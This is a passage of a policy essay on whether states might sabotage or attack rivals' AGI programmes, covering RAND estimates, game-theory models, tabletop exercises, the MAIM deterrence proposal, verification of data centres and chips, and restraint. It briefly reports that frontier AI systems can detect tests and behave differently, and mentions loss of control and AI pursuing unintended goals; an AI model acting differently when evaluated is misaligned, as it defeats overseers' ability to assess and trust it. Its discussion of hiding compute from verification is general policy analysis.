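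An attack becomes likely only if leaders hold several of these beliefs at once. They would have to expect an irreversible shift that left them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction. They would also have to believe that force could prevent it without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway. In that case, RAND warns, "they might roll the iron dice". The study's estimate is low because leaders would find it hard to believe all of this at once, but it does not rule out that some could.

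### Why the leading state may be more tempted

RAND finds an attack more likely from a state that already has AGI, although most of the argument for expecting war concerns lagging states. The leaders of a state with AGI have seen what it can do, whereas a lagging government would have to act on a forecast. They may also recognise when a rival is getting close, because their own programme went through the same stages. And their AGI might help them find the rival's facilities, break into their networks or defend against retaliation.

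The model of preventive war from the first section illustrates how much the means to attack matter. As before, 1 is at stake today and 9 over the future. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a state with a monopoly on AGI would win a war now with probability 0.9, but only 0.5 once its rival also had AGI. A lagging state without AGI would win with probability 0.3 now and 0.1 after its rival had pulled ahead. The monopolist does better to attack if war costs it less than 8, while the lagging state does so only if war costs it less than 2. Doing nothing would leave the lagging state in a far worse position than it would leave the monopolist, but the lagging state is already too weak to gain much from war.

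This result depends heavily on how much AGI helps the state that has it. If AGI raised the monopolist's chance of winning only to 0.6, it would no longer gain by attacking once the cost reached 5, the figure used earlier for a nuclear war. So a state with a monopoly on AGI would have much less reason to attack a nuclear-armed rival if AGI could not overcome the rival's deterrent.

A leading state also has other ways to protect its position. It can try to stay ahead, deny its rival chips, or offer a share of the benefits if the rival limits its programme. If all this fails, the leading state faces a return to rough equality, which is less frightening than disempowerment. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and let it end without attacking the Soviet Union.

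The leading state would probably be most tempted to attack when AGI gave it a real but temporary military advantage. If the advantage were small, it would lose too much by attacking. If the advantage were overwhelming, it could demand that its rival stop, and might never need to carry out the threat. With an advantage between these two, it might be able to attack successfully this year but not next.

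A lagging state that understands this may also fear that the leading state will attack its programme just as it is about to catch up, so it will want to hide its progress. If it believes such a preventive attack is coming soon, it may strike pre-emptively.

### Disbelief and the lack of a clear moment to act

Few leaders have said that they expect superintelligence soon. Rendall and colleagues think this disbelief makes preventive war less likely, but they don't find it reassuring, because the same complacency may lead governments to underestimate the risk that people will lose control of advanced AI.

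Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, most of whom would say that leaders should know how much AI could change the world. According to RAND's findings, leaders who come to believe this are also more likely to consider an attack. He thinks the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders become "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will transform the world. Keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor way to preserve peace, since they will learn about AI from companies and generals anyway, perhaps suddenly.

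Disbelief may already be weakening. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he thinks the stakes are high but does not show that he expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A president could say the same about an ordinary industry that he wanted his country to dominate, and countries do not go to war over falling behind in an ordinary industry.

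Even leaders who believe in superintelligence may find no obvious moment to attack. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts cited by Rendall and colleagues, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived. If experts cannot agree whether a rival has reached AGI, a government will find it hard to use AGI as a trigger for war. Progress also tends to come through successive models, each somewhat better than the last, so an official could always make a reasonable case for waiting for the next one.

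Uncertainty may nevertheless make other kinds of conflict more likely. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI raises the risk of miscalculation. She suggests that faster development could make relations more stable by ending that period sooner. Her argument and the one from disbelief can both be right, because a government that cannot tell how close its rival is to AGI may never find grounds for a deliberate attack but may still misread a cyber intrusion or a sudden change in the rival's military posture.

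### Attacking a nuclear power, and failing

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. From the outside, training an AI model looks like ordinary business. A government that bombed a data centre would have to explain to its allies and its public why it had risked nuclear war, and its evidence would probably be intelligence it could not publish.

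A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how nuclear retaliation discourages a first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the opponent, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the initial cost of acting. A state that waits survives, so its payoff from waiting is about zero. Striking then pays only if the prize is larger than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

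If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with an even chance of success needs a prize larger than 102, and one with a one-in-ten chance needs a prize larger than 910.

The formula also applies to a strike on an AI programme if π is the chance of avoiding retaliation. It shows that the two sides disagree about whether a state that waits will be safe, which those who expect war deny. Suppose that waiting would leave the lagging state worse off by 50, because it would probably lose its independence. The prize needed to justify a strike with an even chance of avoiding retaliation would then fall from 102 to 2. The danger from retaliation is the same in both cases, but the lagging state now has much less to lose by striking.

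An attack might also fail to stop the rival's programme. Rendall and colleagues say that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and that eliminating a rival's AI programme may not be feasible. If the attack failed, the attacker would face retaliation from a rival that still had most of its programme and more reason to speed it up. A government that considers how its rival would respond over the following years may therefore conclude that an attack would delay the programme only briefly and make a lasting enemy of the rival.

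### What game theory adds

RAND's Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) have also used game theory to study competition over AGI. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. They choose once, at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one country will develop AGI, and its strategy determines whether the AGI has lower or higher risks. That country receives a payoff A and the other a payoff B, both above zero. Each country's chance of developing AGI depends on both choices, and both countries have the same beliefs about the benefits and risks.

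In a simplified version with invented numbers, A is 10 and B is 4. If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance. If the AGI is the riskier kind, each country loses 1 in one case and 3 in the other.

| Choices | Expected payoffs if riskier AGI costs each country 1 | Expected payoffs if riskier AGI costs each country 3 |
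|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 7 and 7 | 7 and 7 |
| One accelerates, the other does not | 8 and 4.4 | 6.4 and 2.8 |
| Both accelerate | 6 and 6 | 4 and 4 |

When the cost is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but they get 6 each if both accelerate and 7 each if both hold back. When the cost is 3, each country does better by doing what it expects the other to do. An agreement to hold back is then stable if each side trusts the other to keep it.

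This matches Abraham and colleagues' main result. Both countries tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration. If the risks are larger, the countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues also develop a version of the game that unfolds over time.

Neither country in the model can attack the other. Great-power conflict appears only as one of the risks that make acceleration less attractive. The model also assumes that the country that comes second still gains something (B is above zero), whereas the argument for expecting war starts from the fear that coming second means losing nearly everything. The model therefore explains why rivals might race even when both would prefer not to, but it cannot show whether the loser would fight.

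*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also concerns racing, and it uses "pre-emption" to mean deploying AGI first, not attacking. In its model, fear of catastrophe does not restrain a state from deploying, because waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely. Its rival may deploy instead, and both would suffer the consequences. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state can avoid disaster by holding back. If this is right, governments worried about AI may be much more willing to rush out a dangerous system than to attack a rival, which would make preventive war less likely but would be bad for safety.

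*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) comes closer to the question of attack. Root's first game is a prisoner's dilemma played once between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but each country's incentives lead to mutual sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the competition less stable. The result for repeated play is the most discouraging, because in many games the prospect of meeting again helps players cooperate.

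His last, more hopeful extension adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, proliferation, or AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. These risks could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on limiting the spread of dangerous AI.

Root's results do not contradict RAND's finding that war is improbable, because sabotage can stop well short of war. They do make it harder to argue that rivals will leave each other's programmes alone. But a game like this cannot give a probability of attack, because its result follows from the choices and payoffs its author gives the players. Root's result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues partly because Root's players can interfere with each other, while theirs can only change speed. Real governments also contain people who disagree about the payoffs, and may not see the same options as the modeller.

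### How people behave in simulations

Human players in a simulation can choose options that a formal model leaves out. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play actors in the AI race, including the Chinese and US governments. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers told Axios that this concern had been rising. They have also found that chip supply disruptions in the game slow AI progress without stopping it, and make the situation less stable.

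RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that RAND ran itself. Participants first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company was asking for direct government support after its system had crossed a threshold that the company said represented AGI. The participants stressed the need to understand what was happening at the frontier in both countries, and to build the government's capacity to do so. Those who thought that being first to AGI would bring a large advantage favoured a more aggressive American response.

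The two exercises support RAND's emphasis on beliefs. Players who thought the stakes were higher wanted to do more, and some of those who thought they were losing used force. But neither exercise can show how often real governments would use force. Players know that nobody will die, and a game that lasts a day encourages them to act before it ends. They have also agreed to spend that day thinking about transformative AI, which few heads of government have done. But people in a friendly simulation do not feel the fear or domestic pressure of a real crisis, so the exercises could either overstate or understate the use of force.

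### Why a low probability may not be reassuring

People who fear war can accept RAND's estimate and still think the danger deserves attention. If the chance of an attack that leads to a major war were 1% a year, it would be nearly 10% over a decade, which is a large risk for a war between nuclear powers. A government would also have to consider the chance of smaller attacks that killed people or disrupted the world's chip supply without leading to a wider war.

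The risk may also be spread unevenly across the years, which an average does not show. The chance of attack might be close to zero in nine years out of ten and rise to 10% in the year when a rival's programme appeared to be advancing rapidly. The average would still be about 1% a year, but a government could infer little about the tenth year from nine years without an attack.

Rendall and colleagues describe how such a year might come about. They think governments would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if a rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. Several restraints on war would then fail together, because leaders could no longer dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, the activity would no longer look harmless, and they would have a reason to act at once. Such a process may already be in its early stages, since AI coding agents now do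 a crucial part of AI engineering. Other governments have not treated this as an emergency, perhaps because the systems still depend on human researchers and the gains have been gradual.

The two restraints that might remain if a government fully believed in superintelligence are the threat of nuclear retaliation and the chance that an attack would fail, because neither depends on ignorance. But they would restrain the government less if it thought waiting was just as dangerous, as the formula for a first strike shows.

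War could also come without anyone deciding to attack an AI programme. Rendall and colleagues point out that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and that its disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. An AI race would raise the stakes there for both countries, making a crisis over the island more likely to end in fighting. They also worry that racing will speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A weaker nuclear state that was losing ground might even automate launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. RAND's finding that states are unlikely to attack each other's AI programmes does not reduce these dangers.

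## The case for threatening sabotage to hold rivals back

A credible threat of limited force might prevent both a war and a race for superintelligence. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed such a threat with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer MAIM's critics and present it as a way to make an already dangerous rivalry more stable. CAIS AF, the center's action fund, also made deterrence one of three pillars of its advice to the US government on the AI Action Plan.

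### What the policy would involve

Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project before it succeeded. The rival would expect this and so would not try. Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage pre-emption, although it would usually be prevention.

They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers, unlike in today's AI-assisted research. They single it out because it could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could overcome, and because it would leave so little room for human oversight that the developer might lose control of the result. Loss of control would threaten the leading state's allies as much as its enemies, so the allies would also have reason to object.

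The response would follow an escalation ladder that states declare in advance. It would start with narrow, covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI. A leading state that knows the next step can back down before it comes. A lagging state can find out whether a mild measure is enough before it tries a harsher one.

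Other parts of the proposal would make sabotage less deadly and less likely to result from a mistake. States would build large data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would discuss which AI projects they found intolerable and open their data centres to some form of inspection, so that nobody attacked one that only ran consumer services. They would also avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation.

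That last recommendation would leave a state's most valuable industry exposed. The superpowers accepted a similar vulnerability in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their missile defences to preserve mutual deterrence. But the recommendation conflicts with RAND's advice to harden data centres so that an attack would achieve too little to be worth trying. Hendrycks and his colleagues want sabotage to remain easy enough to deter anyone from racing. A government cannot fully do both, and its choice depends on whether it is more afraid of an attack or of an AI project that nobody can stop.

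### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because the victim could destroy the attacker in return. Mutual assured destruction deters by punishment, because an attack might succeed but would leave the attacker worse off. MAIM deters mainly by denial, since it is meant to convince the leading state that its project will fail.

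MAIM relies on denial rather than punishment, so it needs neither a retaliatory force that can survive a first strike nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. A developer that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason not to start, no matter who would do it. But while a nuclear power can wait to respond until an attack is under way, a government practising MAIM must act before the harm occurs, based on a forecast of what a rival's project will become. If the forecast is wrong, that government has started the hostilities.

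In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and that the other three are in doubt. Their list builds partly on a commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's doubt about MAIM | Answer from MAIM's defenders |
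|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger | AI progress has no equally distinct moment | Fully automated AI research is distinct enough, and vague threats can also deter |
| The victim sees the attack coming | Projects may be hidden or hard to judge | Large projects are hard to hide today, and inspections would help |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the source of an attack | Anonymous sabotage deters too |
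| Retaliatory forces survive | Nobody knows whether they would | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
| Retaliation almost certainly works | Sabotage may fail or only cause delay | Frontier AI depends on a few large sites with poor security |
| The weapons stay under their owner's control | Advanced AI might not | This is one more reason to stop a reckless project |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Governments do not yet think this way | Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

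Hendrycks and Khoja find such comparisons unhelpful, since nuclear deterrence has lasted even though its own assumptions have often been strained. They are right that MAIM doesn't need retaliatory forces that can survive an attack, or knowledge of who attacked. But it does need a recognisable trigger, a way of seeing when a rival reaches it, and sabotage that works. They also ask less of MAIM than of nuclear deterrence, because it would have to last only some years, until states could move to a more verifiable arrangement.

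### Prediction and recommendation

Predicting that states will sabotage each other's AI projects is different from favoring a system of mutual threats, and someone can do either without the other. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original proposal blurred the two, and a defender of MAIM who replied beneath their article conceded that the proposal could have been clearer.

Delaney separates them in his later article for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. He breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leading state and China as the lagging one. First, China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Second, China acts to prevent this and delays American AI by at least six months. Third, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He gives the first step a probability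 of about 70%, and each later step about 60% if the steps before it happen, so the probability of all three is about 25%. Raising each figure by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%. On Delaney's estimates, then, MAIM is a serious possibility, but not the default condition that Hendrycks and his colleagues describe.

The three steps also affect each other. If China expects the United States to escalate, it is less likely to attempt sabotage. If American leaders expect sabotage followed by a humiliating retreat, they may decide not to race, or not to race visibly.

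Whether to encourage MAIM depends on how the possible outcomes compare. Delaney considers three: a nuclear war that grows out of sabotage, a negotiated slowdown that gives researchers longer to make AI safe but leaves the future shared between the United States and China, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not resist. In an example with invented numbers, an American official values a shared future at 90% of an American-led one, and values nuclear war or uncontrolled AI at zero. If the chance of making superintelligence safe is 50% in a race and 80% after a slowdown, MAIM is worth encouraging if its chance of ending in nuclear war is below about 31%. If the chance of safety in a race is already 70%, that limit falls to about 3%. Two officials who agree about China and nuclear war can therefore disagree about MAIM because one is more optimistic about safety research.

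The measures Delaney lists for people who prefer MAIM to an American race include making China more aware of the risks of racing to superintelligence, and more worried about them. This would raise the risk of war in order to make deterrence work, because disbelief in those risks is one of the main reasons an attack is now unlikely. People who prefer an American race would instead harden data centres and promise severe retaliation. Both camps have reason to support research on verification, which would keep open the option of enforcing an agreement.

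### Where to draw the line

Deterrence requires the leading state to know, at least roughly, what it must not do. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI development has a usable red line, because the leading state could approach superintelligence in small steps.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives only his own views, explains why even a red line at automated AI research would be hard to police. AI's help to researchers grows gradually, so there may be no particular day when assisted research becomes autonomous. A company that trains a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research, whether or not it means to. Developers cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they can improve a model considerably after training. By the time a foreign government was sure that a rival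 had automated its research, it might have very little time left to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague, but deny that deterrence needs a precise one. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Delaney adds that it is unclear exactly what a Russian aircraft near NATO territory would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew intrusions would go unpunished.

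These examples differ from AI in ways that make them less reassuring. Russia loses little by keeping its aircraft well away from the border, and anyone who attacks a power grid knows that it is a hostile act. An AI company might have to give up its most profitable research to stay well clear of an uncertain line, and it might cross the line without noticing. Ambiguity deters best when the safe side is obvious and staying there requires little sacrifice. Neither condition holds in AI, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize continuing talks between governments about how they would respond to particular developments. If the talks fail, they would use mild sabotage to show the leader where the line is.

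### What a rival could see

Even an agreed line is useless if nobody can tell when a state has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) calls this the critical weakness of MAIM. How serious the weakness is depends on what a government can learn from each of its sources.

Satellites are best at showing large construction projects. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. Infrared images can also help show that a data centre is in use, because constantly running chips keep the building within a narrow range of temperatures. But according to *Mechanisms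 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellites are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI.

Chip purchases help to fill that gap. So few companies can make the most advanced chips that sales records show a good deal about who owns them. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all of them, three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for producing them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and about 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The chips are harder to locate. Epoch found the buildings that house only 15% of them, although it looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an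 intelligence agency should do better.

A government could try to hide a project in several places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train a model on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but only under demanding conditions, since large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance. Maintenance would be easier in a mine. The simplest method is to put the chips in what looks like an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract no attention. But data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' documents, news reports and social media posts could reveal a hidden site.

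Spies inside a company can report on its unreleased models and its plans. Arnold thinks China has the easier task. Security at American companies is lax, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. But the United States benefits because leading Chinese companies often publish their models. If one side sees much more than the other, the side that sees less has more reason to assume the worst.

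The victim of espionage also cannot tell monitoring from theft, because a spy who reports on a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying, yet botched missions still nearly caused dangerous escalation. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say that MAIM would also need companies' security to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and other private groups but weak enough to let rival states watch and sabotage the work.

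A company's public releases may not include its best model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than its American competitors. Arnold cites a report that officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. DeepSeek's developers partly credited better algorithms, which can't be measured by satellite or from chip sales. Washington learned of the advance because DeepSeek published the model, and might have learned of it much later if the company had kept it secret.

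Companies' progress may be hidden even from their own governments. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, many of them at several sites. A president who assured Beijing that nobody was automating AI research might be sincere but wrong. Inspectors with access to a model could also misjudge it. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently when they do.

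A determined rival could probably learn where most of the large data centres are, who has bought most of the chips and what the published models can do. It would find it much harder to learn how good the unpublished algorithms are, how close a company is to automating its research, and what the government would do with the result.

### How mistakes could start a war

Such evidence can lead a government to see a threat that does not exist. In Arnold's example, American officials notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. They order sabotage, and China retaliates. A government may also miss a real threat, such as a powerful new model design, until only the most severe measures could still work.

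The harder a government tries to avoid missing a threat, the more false alarms it will act on. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is automating its AI research, and that an intelligence service would raise the alarm in 90% of such cases but also in 10% of harmless ones. These figures are invented, and the 90% is generous. Even so, only about a third of the alarms would be genuine. A second, equally reliable and independent sign would raise that share to about 80%. But two reports that both rely on chip purchases are not independent, and a government that expected a sudden breakthrough might be afraid to wait for another source.

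A rival that fears sabotage may make its progress harder to judge by spreading false information that understates it. If the other side catches the rival lying, even its honest statements lose credibility. Secret cyberattacks can also mislead a government, which might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already compromised its systems.

Arnold also describes a spiral like the one between Fearon's gunslingers, in which each state is tempted to strike first because it expects the other to attack once a breakthrough seems near.

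Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would endanger the peace in any race for superintelligence. They accept that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. In their view, MAIM at least gives governments a graduated set of limited responses and a reason to accept inspections. This is a good answer if governments adopt both the responses and the inspections. But cyber agencies already prepare sabotage, while inspections need the rival's consent. A government could easily end up making threats without getting inspections, and then a false alarm would do more damage than if nobody had prepared to act on it.

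### Sabotage that fails, or provokes retaliation

Deterrence by denial works only if the leading state expects its project to fail. Abecassis doubts that sabotage would make it fail. Developers watch large training runs closely, and if someone corrupts a run, they can go back to an earlier saved version. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. Physically destroying fabs and data centres might do more, but would be much harder to keep limited.

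Suppose that superintelligence would be worth 100 to the leading state, that trying to build it costs 10, and that stopping is worth nothing. The threat of sabotage will then deter the state only if sabotage has at least a 90% chance of ruining the project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, make the related point that a state loses about as much by stopping as by being sabotaged, since its programme ends either way, so it may as well try.

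Sabotage needs a lower chance of success to deter a state that gains something by stopping. If a state that held back could expect a secure place in a shared future, worth 40 to it, a 50% chance of success would be enough. The threat therefore works much better alongside an assurance that the other side will also hold back.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat would be useful even against a state that raced regardless. The state would have to divert money from research to protection. It might choose safer methods if its rivals tied their harshest threats to an intelligence recursion. And if it ignored every warning, other governments would know that its intentions were bad. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect a state to persist that far. But if one did, other governments might become certain of its intentions just as their mild options ran out, which would be dangerous.

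The leading state can also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and the United States, expecting this, might treat their threats as a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action. Escalating one step at a time would show that Beijing was serious. However, Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage might eventually use up the available methods as defences improve, after which the threat would be empty.

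If sabotage cannot stop a project, a government that wants to keep its threat effective must threaten harm outside the AI industry. Abecassis regards this as a change from denial to punishment, which carries a much greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think those words better describe the bid for dominance, and they see the threat as self-defence. They expect public opinion to shift in their favour as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. Even then, other governments would accept a plea of self-defence as legitimate only if they had evidence of what the leader had been doing.

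### Racing to finish first

A state that expects sabotage may try to finish its AI project before it happens. According to Barnett and Scher, stability requires rivals to detect and respond to such an attempt in less than the breakout time, which is the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Suppose rivals would need two months to notice, one to decide and two more for sabotage to take effect. They would be just in time to stop a six-month breakout, but their threat would not deter a three-month one because the sabotage would come too late.

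Estimates of how long an intelligence recursion would take vary widely. Arnold cites the possibility of a takeoff within days or even minutes, and Abecassis thinks a recursion might happen too fast for anyone to identify and respond to it. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. If they are right, there would be time to react, but perhaps not carefully.

A developer that might lose its project to sabotage next month has a reason to skip safety tests that would take until then, and to hand more of the work to AI systems because they are faster. MAIM might therefore encourage the reckless behaviour it is supposed to prevent. Its defenders can answer that hiding and hardening a project is slow and expensive, so a state that tries to escape sabotage falls behind. That argument is persuasive if the state would have to build new underground data centres, but less so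 if it could speed up its research with the chips and software it already has.

### Earlier and more visible red lines

The revision MIRI published keeps deterrence but moves the red line. Abecassis sets out seven conditions for deterrence to work. A state must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, and others must be able to monitor the line and communicate it. The threatening state must be both able and willing to act. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain from crossing the line, and the other side must respond to incentives. He thinks MAIM fails most clearly on the conditions about the line.

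One problem with the argument is that it is circular. Hendrycks and his colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, but a government cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it would need inspections to detect.

Abecassis proposes drawing the line at activity that outsiders can already see. States would act against the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres, rather than wait for automated research. A state would then have to do something visible long before it had a dangerous model, which would give its rivals more time. A serious drawback is that such a line would also hold back medical, scientific and commercial uses of AI that threaten nobody. Abecassis accepts that his version would prevent advanced AI from being developed at all for a time, whereas MAIM is meant to police how states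 develop it.

An early line also requires limits at home, because a government could hardly threaten a rival over data centres that it allowed its own companies to build. Delaney similarly argues that Chinese sabotage would probably provoke American escalation if China kept racing, but might lead to a settlement if China offered to slow down too.

Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, look for ways to improve visibility and lengthen breakout times. States could let each other monitor their AI facilities, much as the Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory. They could agree early on not to put data centres in bunkers or submarines. They could also dismantle some data centres and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. Deleting dangerous models would be harder to verify, because it is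 hard to prove that no copy remains.

With enough of these changes, mutual threats begin to resemble an agreement. Barnett and Scher want countries to build what they call an Off Switch, the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, and then to halt it. Under threatened sabotage, they rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They rate both risks as low under an internationally coordinated halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and the low ones depend on the world managing to set up the halt, which they admit would be difficult.

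Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty along these lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, though they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. It would cap the computation used to train any model, track AI chips, and ban research that moved towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify. The research ban addresses the weakness that DeepSeek exposed, that better algorithms can make a limit on computation obsolete, but it would also be the hardest part to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI, treats the research restrictions as a separate problem, with some research banned outright and other research allowed under monitoring.

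Better algorithms would gradually weaken the early red lines too. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into tracking new chips, monitoring known chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model. A red line based on large data centres would therefore work best now, which is a reason to negotiate soon.

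Abecassis asks why governments do not already threaten each other over AI, beyond imposing export controls. His own proposal makes the question more pressing, because the activities easiest for outsiders to see also look the most innocent. Few governments would risk war over a large building full of computers. They might be readier to act if its owner had signed a treaty not to build it, since the building would then be evidence of a broken promise. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, called for something similar, an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

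Hendrycks and Khoja expect the opposite order, in which mutual vulnerability comes first and gives states a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. Two of the three RAND critiques of their argument favor strategies that do not rely on the threat at all. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States resilient enough to withstand whatever AI brings. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint.

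## The case for restraint and reassurance

A state that would attack a rival's AI programme out of fear might hold back if it had less to fear. Under a strategy of restraint, the leading state would try to convince others that it would not use its advantage to destroy them, whereas MAIM leaves their fear in place and tries to make racing not worthwhile. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might reassure other states in this way. They argue that restraint deserves to be weighed against other ways of avoiding war, but do not claim that it is the best.

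### What the leader would promise

Patell and Guest define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to undermine another country's survival. A restrained state would promise not to trample its adversaries even if AI made it easy. The leader could still build superintelligence and become far richer than everyone else, so it would give up less by promising this than by agreeing to slow down. But the promise also offers the lagging state less. The leader could still demand a great deal without threatening anyone's survival, and in Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because of the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects to be destroyed.

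Patell and Guest doubt that any available measure would fully reassure adversaries who were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to trample them. But adversaries may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would use the advantage that way. In the earlier example, a lagging government that saw a 20% chance of being disempowered could accept up to 10 percentage points of added risk of nuclear war for a strike that halved this chance. If reassurance cut the chance that the leader would abuse its power from 50% to 20%, the chance of being disempowered would fall to 8%, and the most added risk the government could accept would fall to 4 points. It would still not trust the leader, but it would have much less reason to attack. A promise of restraint might also need to last only until the lagging state caught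 up.

### Why most costly signals fail

States can easily say things they don't mean, so they often show their intentions by accepting some loss. In Fearon's models of such signals, a state usually wants to prove that it will fight. Patell and Guest adapt these models to a leading state that wants to prove it will not.

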